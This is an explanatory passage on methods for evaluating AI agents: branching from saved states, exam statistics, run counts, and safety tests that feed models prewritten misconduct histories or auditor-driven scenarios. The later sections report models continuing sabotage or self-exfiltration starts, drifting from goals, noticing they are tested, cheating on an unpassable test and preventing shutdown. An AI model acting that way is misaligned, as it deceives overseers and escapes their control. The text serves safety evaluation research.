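4. Repeat step 3 many times with different random choices, and count how often the agent succeeds.

The result estimates the value of the history at that point,

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t, \pi, \text{remaining steps})$$

where $\pi$ is the agent. By estimating $V$ at many steps of a failed run, the researchers could see where the agent's prospects fell. Four language models had also read each transcript and marked the first mistake. At 67% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall at all.

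The biggest fall typically came 28% of the way through a run, often before the agent had edited any code. If a tester starts two models from states saved halfway through, the comparison will leave out many of the decisions that cause failures. The 28% figure is rough, because even hundreds of continuations per run often don't identify the exact step.

Shen's team studied one agent at a time, but the same procedure can compare models. In *Reach or Solve?* (2026), one version of a model works up to a certain state and another continues from an exact copy of that state. One version had learned from demonstrations and the other from reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the reinforcement learning version was better both at reaching useful states and at finishing from them. Its lead at finishing was larger from states it had reached itself, because the task was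 more often still solvable from those states.

The measured difference therefore depends on which model's states the tester uses. In the invented example, A leads B by 5 points on A's mix of tasks and by 6 on B's, but the two figures could be much further apart in practice. A fair design would collect states from both models' runs, have both models continue from all of them, and report the results separately for each model's states.

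Many comparisons instead start every model from work done by a separate model. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models the same unfinished tasks, begun by GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite were best at finding the relevant code when given a structured summary of the earlier work, but GPT-5.4 was best at carrying on from the recorded progress. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in the second result because the researchers had used it to write and screen those tasks.

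Even giving two models the same state doesn't settle which is better at continuing from it, because the ranking can depend on the form in which they receive it. On the tasks about continuing from recorded progress, Kimi K2 scored 82.8 and Gemini 78.0 when they read the latest part of the transcript. When they read a structured summary of the same length, Kimi K2 scored 79.5 and Gemini 85.8.

*SWE-Shift* (2026) runs each coding agent to a checkpoint, then resumes it twice from its own saved workspace and history, once with a relevant update to the task and once without. The difference between the two continuations shows how well the agent copes with the update. Comparing these differences across agents removes some of the effect of their different work before the checkpoint, though one agent's workspace may still be harder to adapt than another's. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided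 User Simulation* (2026) similarly branches conversations from a saved point, using different replies from the simulated user.

Branching takes a lot of computation. Shen's team needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run. It could not rebuild about a quarter of the runs it tried because their commands printed different values each time. With 32 continuations per model from a single state, a difference between models of less than about 25 percentage points could be due to chance. Averaging over many states reduces this uncertainty.

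### Why exam statistics work for tasks but not for steps

Examiners have long compared people who answered different questions. In an adaptive exam, a computer gives harder questions to candidates who are doing well, so the share of right answers says little by itself. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. In its simplest form, candidate $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

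$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the candidate's ability and $\beta_j$ the question's difficulty. A candidate who gets half the questions of difficulty 2 right has an ability of 2. One who gets 73% of the questions of difficulty 0 right has an ability of 1, and so ranks lower despite having more right answers.

This works reasonably well for agents when each question is a whole task, because every agent then starts from the same point. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into a part for the model, $\theta_m$, and a part for the scaffold, $\theta_s$:

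$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

Few agents appear on several leaderboards, but many models and scaffolds do, so the split puts results from different leaderboards on one scale. It can also be used to predict how a known model will perform with a known scaffold when the two haven't been tested together. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. Much of this accuracy comes from differences in task difficulty, since a forecast based only on each task's average success rate did so 85% of the time.

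The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, and Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models for particular scaffolds. The flight-delay experiment already suggests an exception, since the pi scaffold gained more from the larger model than the others did. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits a single ability to each agent and cautions that this estimate may also reflect the agent's scaffold, tools and noise.

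Scoring agents as if they were taking an adaptive exam causes problems when the questions are steps within a run. In an adaptive exam, earlier answers affect only which question comes next, and each question is equally hard for everyone of the same ability, whatever they answered before. An agent's earlier outputs change the next step itself, as when the booking agent has to continue from a search for the wrong day. After the first few steps, two agents may also have no situation in common, which leaves nothing to link their scales.

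The theory also assumes that answers are independent once ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this fails when two questions depend on a further shared factor, because success on one then carries information about the other. The steps of a run share their whole history. If the outcomes of $n$ steps have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth only about

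$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. With $\rho = 0.3$, a run of 20 steps is worth about three. A tester who treats all 20 as independent will report far too narrow a margin of error.

Finally, the simple formula gives each candidate a single ability, so the candidate with the higher $\theta$ has the better chance on every question. The formula therefore can't reproduce the misread-date example, in which one invented model was better on clean histories and the other on histories with the mistake. Some versions of the theory allow several abilities, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two distinct abilities within planning alone. But adding abilities doesn't solve the problem that each agent shapes its own questions.

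### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can also take different paths. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times, for 60,000 runs. Scores from single passes through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. They varied even at temperature 0, where one combination scored from 19.8% to 25.2%.

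Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

Suppose a tester runs two agents $n$ times each, and an agent's score has a standard deviation of $s$ from run to run. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

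$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The median $s$ in the SWE-bench experiment was 1.5 points, so detecting a difference of two points takes about nine runs per agent. The table adds figures from the flight-delay experiment and from *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for automatically improving an agent's scaffold:

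| Comparison | True difference | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on SWE-bench Verified | 5 points | 2 |
| | 2 points | 9 |
| | 1 point | 36 |
| Scaffold-improvement methods on SpreadsheetBench | 3.4 points | 5 |
| | 1.2 points | 33 |
| Scaffold-improvement methods on Terminal-Bench | 3.4 points | 23 |
| | 1.2 points | 181 |
| Scaffolds on the flight-delay task | the largest observed with each of two models | 39 and 113 |

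The 3.4 points are the median improvement reported in nine papers on such methods, so a single run of each method can't reliably confirm a typical claimed improvement. Ge and colleagues put the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. At that price, detecting a one-point difference between two agents would cost at least $25,000.

These numbers cover only the chance variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. A different sample of 500 tasks would shift an agent's score by about two points even if the tester averaged a thousand runs per task. Part of this shift cancels out when both agents attempt the same tasks. The rest limits what the benchmark can show about other tasks.

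On a single task, chance can outweigh the difference between agents. In the flight-delay experiment, runs of one combination typically varied by more than the full range of the averages of six combinations. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the averages of three runs each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. Even GLM-5.3's clear advantage over the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash disappeared in 28% of single-run comparisons.

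A team that only wants a good result needs far fewer runs. The researchers rejected programs that broke the task's data rules, then kept the best of three attempts, judged on data the agents were allowed to use. On hidden data, the typical program chosen this way beat a typical single attempt by almost as much as the gain from switching to the larger model.

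## Safety tests with histories the model did not write

A threat snapshot starts every model at the point where it reads an attacker's text. Safety testers use the same shortcut to study misconduct by the model itself, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server. Such acts are too rare to wait for. If an agent starts one such act in every 100,000 runs, a tester needs about 50 million runs to see 500. Testers therefore write the beginning of the misconduct themselves, present it to the model as its own earlier work, and see whether it continues.

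### Misconduct already under way

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, describe a misalignment-continuation test built from 500 invented runs:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a run in which an agent does something seriously wrong. A second model checks whether the run looks real, and the pipeline revises it until it passes.
2. The tester finds the messages that show misconduct, picks one at random from the last quarter of them and cuts the run just before it.
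3. The model under test reads everything before the cut as if it had written the agent's part, then produces one response.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the response continues the misconduct and whether it admits that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Far fewer responses included an admission that anything had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 included one most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in less than 10%.

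Newer models did better, but Wang and colleagues list several possible reasons. The models may have become more inclined to return to proper conduct, which the test is meant to measure, or better at recognizing that the earlier actions were wrong. They may also have become better at noticing that someone else wrote the history, or that the scenario is a test. These last two abilities would raise the score without making the model safer in use.

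### When a fixed test gives the deployment risk

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, states when a static safety test measures the risk in deployment. The argument concerns tests that score a fixed set of responses. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives response $y$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability of $y$ in the fixed set. The loss $\ell(x,y)$ says how bad a response is, from 0 to $L$. The on-policy and off-policy risks are

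$$R_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

Both formulas use the same prompts. Given that, the two risks are certain to be equal for every possible loss only if the model's responses have the same distribution as the fixed ones on practically every prompt. For one particular loss they can also agree by luck, for example if the fixed responses are worse than the model's on some prompts and better on others. In general,

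$$|R_{\text{on}} - R_{\text{off}}| \le 2L\cdot \text{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a loss that is never negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Even so, a distance of 0.1 allows the rate of misconduct to differ by ten percentage points, which is no help with something that happens once in 100,000 runs.

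*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after further training. It calculates how much that training raised the probability of a prepared bad answer relative to a prepared good one. A bad answer can become far more probable and still almost never appear, so the study also samples the models' own answers and grades them separately.

A continuation test differs from Razeghi's case because the tested model does write its own response. As in deployment simulation, only the histories differ, so the distance in the bound is now the one between the written histories and those that the model produces in use. If the model almost never gets into such situations by itself, that distance is close to 1, and the bound allows any difference at all. A continuation test therefore can't estimate how often a model will misbehave. At best, it estimates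 the last factor in

$$\Pr(\text{continued misconduct}) = \Pr(\text{starts}) \times \Pr(\text{continues} \mid \text{its own start})$$

and it does that only if the model treats a written start as it would treat its own.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

A model may copy a history it would never have produced. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulation where an agent invests for a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions. The researchers measured goal drift, which for a fully invested fund is the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

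In the original test, each agent ran the fund from the start. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the newer models barely drifted. The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal in the original test, mostly moved even further from it.

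Another experiment gave the agent a temporary goal of cutting emissions, after which it had to return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini again did the early work, including the first ten steps after the switch. The researchers also built a second simulation, in which the agent sorts patients in an emergency room and has to put insured patients first. The table shows how the newer models did after taking over:

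| Model | Trading, after a drifting run | Trading, after a temporary goal of 32 steps | Emergency room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept the goal | Recovered fully | Recovered |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept the goal | Some drift | Recovered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Some drift | Some drift | Recovered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Some drift | Recovered in one of two tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Some drift | Some drift | Recovered |
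| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Some drift | Recovered |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Some drift | Some drift in both tests |

With a temporary goal of 16 steps instead of 32, the thinking version of Gemini recovered fully as well.

A model can show "some drift" without having adopted the wrong goal, because an agent that takes over the fund inherits its stocks as well as its messages. After the temporary goal, most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt tells the agent to use the whole budget. An agent that had merely overlooked the old stocks would get the same score. GPT-5-mini got a perfect result after the drifting run when the prompt spelled out this requirement, but it drifted with a vaguer prompt. Giving the models the same messages with a clean portfolio would separate the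 effect of the text from that of the holdings. Overlooked stocks can't explain the drift in Qwen3 and Gemini, though, because it grew after they took over.

The models recovered much better in the emergency room. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but the runs also differed in length and in the values at stake. Each model had five runs in the emergency room and ten in trading, and the most striking result depends on one drifting run. The table is therefore better evidence that inheritance happens than of how prone each model is to it.

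A history can be artificial even when the model wrote all of the agent's turns, if it wrote them under different instructions. In a further experiment, each model spent 15 steps maximising profit, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt so that it appeared to have asked for low emissions from the start. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude usually switched when it could think first.

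How much these results matter depends on how people use the agent. If it will take over work from weaker agents, it will have to continue from histories that those agents wrote, as in these tests. For an agent that will work alone, the near-zero drift over 30 steps is better evidence, at least for tasks of that length.

### Can a model tell that text was inserted?

The opposite error occurs if a model behaves well because it recognises that the history isn't its own. Wang and colleagues call the ability to tell one's own earlier output from inserted or edited text "prefill awareness". It is hard to measure with misconduct, because a model that refuses to continue may simply be objecting to the content. They therefore started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games:

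1. They asked the model each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions where it chose the same option every time.
2. They inserted text that argued for the other option. It went into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn.
3. They let the model continue, and GPT-5 judged whether it ended up supporting the inserted choice. If it didn't, it had resisted.
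4. They asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where the text went, and never disowned an answer that was really its own. Detection and resistance often came apart. When the text went into its reasoning, the responses divided roughly as follows:

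| | Resisted the inserted choice | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "not me" | 24% | 11% |
| Answered "me" | 25% | 40% |

In half of the cases where the model resisted, it did so without detecting that the history was not its own, so a tester who only asked the model whether it wrote the history would miss much of the effect on its behaviour.

Resistance and detection seem to depend on different cues. All eight models resisted the inserted reasoning much more often when it opposed their usual choice than when it supported that choice. Detection by the Claude models depended more on style. They detected the reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, but resistance did not consistently change. When the researchers went to an extreme and rewrote the text in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of it. Gemma 3 27B disowned 33% of the pirate text and 1% of text in capitals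 with exclamation marks, but 96% of text in a cutesy internet style.

The 9% to 35% range also depends on how the researchers prompted the models. With the strongest prompting they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Warning models beforehand that text might be inserted raised detection, but also led them to deny more often that they had written their own text.

### The missing control for the 88% figure

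In the continuation test with 500 invented runs, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases, a much higher rate than in the experiment with harmless choices. Wang and colleagues had no comparable runs in which Opus 4.5 really had done something seriously wrong, so it is unknown how often it would also answer "not me" about its own misconduct. The high rate therefore does not show that the model can recognise its own text, because a model that answered "not me" whenever it read about something bad would score 100% on this test.

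A harmless insertion can serve as a partial control. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gave five smaller models harmful inserted text and harmless text of the same length, then asked whether they had intended it. Two Qwen models said they had intended the harmless text about as often as their own, but their rates for the harmful text were 22 and 42 percentage points lower, apparently because they were reacting to the harm. Two Gemma models also denied intending the harmless text, which fits better with recognizing that the text was not theirs. Opus 4.5 could therefore be reacting to harm or recognizing text it did not write.

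The question may also have raised the figure, because it mentioned a "prefill attack" and came after the model had responded to the history. When Wang and colleagues asked about ordinary runs without mentioning insertion, nearly every model did little better than guessing.

Those ordinary runs were coding tasks from SWE-bench, harmless agent tasks and everyday chats. Each model saw both its own runs and other models' runs, so this time there was a control. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model correctly identifies its own runs and how often it correctly identifies runs that are not its own. Guessing gives 50%. With the basic question wording, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on coding and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding and 74% on chats. A general ability to recognize one's own work would be unlikely to produce opposite patterns in two strong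 models.

Some answers relied on clues unrelated to authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say a coding run was their own if it had succeeded. Gemini once claimed a run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with passing tests, and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". In misconduct tests, the same tendency could lead models to disown work because it went badly.

The test software sometimes introduced another clue when it reloaded saved conversations, by adding hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. People using the viewer couldn't see the tags, but the tested model could, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for answering "not me". Removing the tags lowered its attribution rate on chats from 34% to 10%. On coding runs the rate rose by nine percentage points, but with 47 runs in each version this could be chance. Testers can prevent this error by reading the exact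 text that reaches the model.

In a further experiment, researchers gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an untouched one about 80% of the time. The conversations came from public collections, so Opus 4.6 hadn't written the untouched turns either. It was detecting turns that didn't fit the conversation, which is useful for finding inserted text but different from recognising its own writing. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its responses.

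### Errors in both directions

A made-up comparison shows how these errors could mislead a developer. Model C starts serious misconduct in one of every 10,000 runs and continues it in 30% of those runs. In a continuation test, it recognises that 60% of the histories are not its own and never continues the misconduct in them. Model D never starts misconduct, but in the test it imitates the prewritten misconduct 20% of the time.

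| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Continues in the test | 12% | 20% |
| Continues after its own start | 30% | Never starts |
| Continued misconduct per 100,000 runs | 3 | 0 |

The test makes D look worse than C, although only C misbehaves by itself. D's score would matter if D had to take over from other agents or if users could write its earlier turns.

The evidence that models imitate the history they are given is stronger than the evidence that they behave well because they recognise it as not their own. In the trading simulation, models that kept their goal when they worked alone lost it after a history they had not written, and the experiments on self-conditioning found similar effects with wrong answers. The most relevant result on recognition is evidence against it as a cause of good behaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated their preference experiment with questions about ethics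 and about whether the model would seek power. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the time, up from 49% with harmless choices, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it usually blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, as in "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

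So a model can reject objectionable text without recognising that someone else wrote it. But the questions were short, and the researchers could observe only the models' answers. A foreign style might still influence a model that doesn't report noticing it, particularly in a long run with many tool calls.

Newer models still show signs of both problems. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it did better on most other measures of alignment. It was also significantly more likely than earlier models to write about being tested.

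### Auditors that respond to the model

An alternative is to let the tested model write its own part of the history. Petri, the tool whose rankings closely matched those from old public chats, does this with three models. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how an audit works:

1. A person writes a short description of the behaviour to test. In one example, the user is near the start of a manic episode and wants support for reckless plans.
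2. A model called the auditor writes the system prompt and the user's first message. This user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada.
3. The model under test, called the target, replies. The auditor reads the reply and writes the next message, and it makes up a result for any tool that the target calls.
4. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The target forgets the abandoned branch, but the auditor remembers it.
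5. A judge model reads the whole record and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as flattery. It also scores how realistic the conversation was and whether the auditor did its job.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that the auditor's option to write text as the target is off by default because many frontier models no longer support it. With the option off, the target writes all its own earlier turns, which removes the foreign style and most of the risk of imitation. The auditor can also follow up on an unexpected weakness, whereas a prewritten history tests only what its writer thought of.

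Going back lets the auditor discard a reply that urges caution and try a milder request, which changes what the result means. A target that gives in on 5% of branches would give in at least once in 37% of audits with nine independent branches. The surviving branch contains the target's own replies, but the auditor has chosen the ones that led towards misconduct. The judge also reads all the branches together, so it must track which warning signs the target had seen in each. If a milder request for help with a road trip no longer mentions the savings account, a target that agrees to it has not ignored that warning.

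The conversations also differ from model to model, which makes the results harder to compare. A target that readily answers questions may lead the auditor to more dangerous ones than a target that is slow to cooperate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target on 181 scenarios with two different auditors and had three models judge every conversation, which reduces the influence of any one auditor or judge. The scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with other models' scores, because their absolute size depends on how many of the scenarios invite a given behaviour.

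An invented scenario can look like a test even if the target model wrote half of it. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and the team also revised the scenarios. The two changes together reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Misconduct stayed at about the same level for most targets. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but they probably had not become more careful. The more realistic scenarios hid the opportunity for misconduct among routine material, and some models seem to have missed it, so a low score can mean that the model did not notice it.

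Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to work with. To measure realism, they asked a judge to tell an audit from a real conversation, much as OpenAI did for its simulated tools. The judge mistook the audit for the real conversation 4.6% of the time without these materials and 32.8% with them. The scenarios gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test it could not pass honestly, and the added realism did not significantly change how often it cheated. The less realistic audits were apparently not misleading for this model and this kind of cheating, though a model might change its behaviour only once it can no longer tell a test from real use. Anthropic, which has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, later released an add-on that runs the target inside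 the scaffold it would have in real use.

Better materials help less when the scenario is suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, audits with real materials almost never passed for real. Rewriting the scenario raised the share that did to 15%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit for chats, where the harmful subject and the unnatural course of the conversations revealed that they were audits. Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, and it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests.
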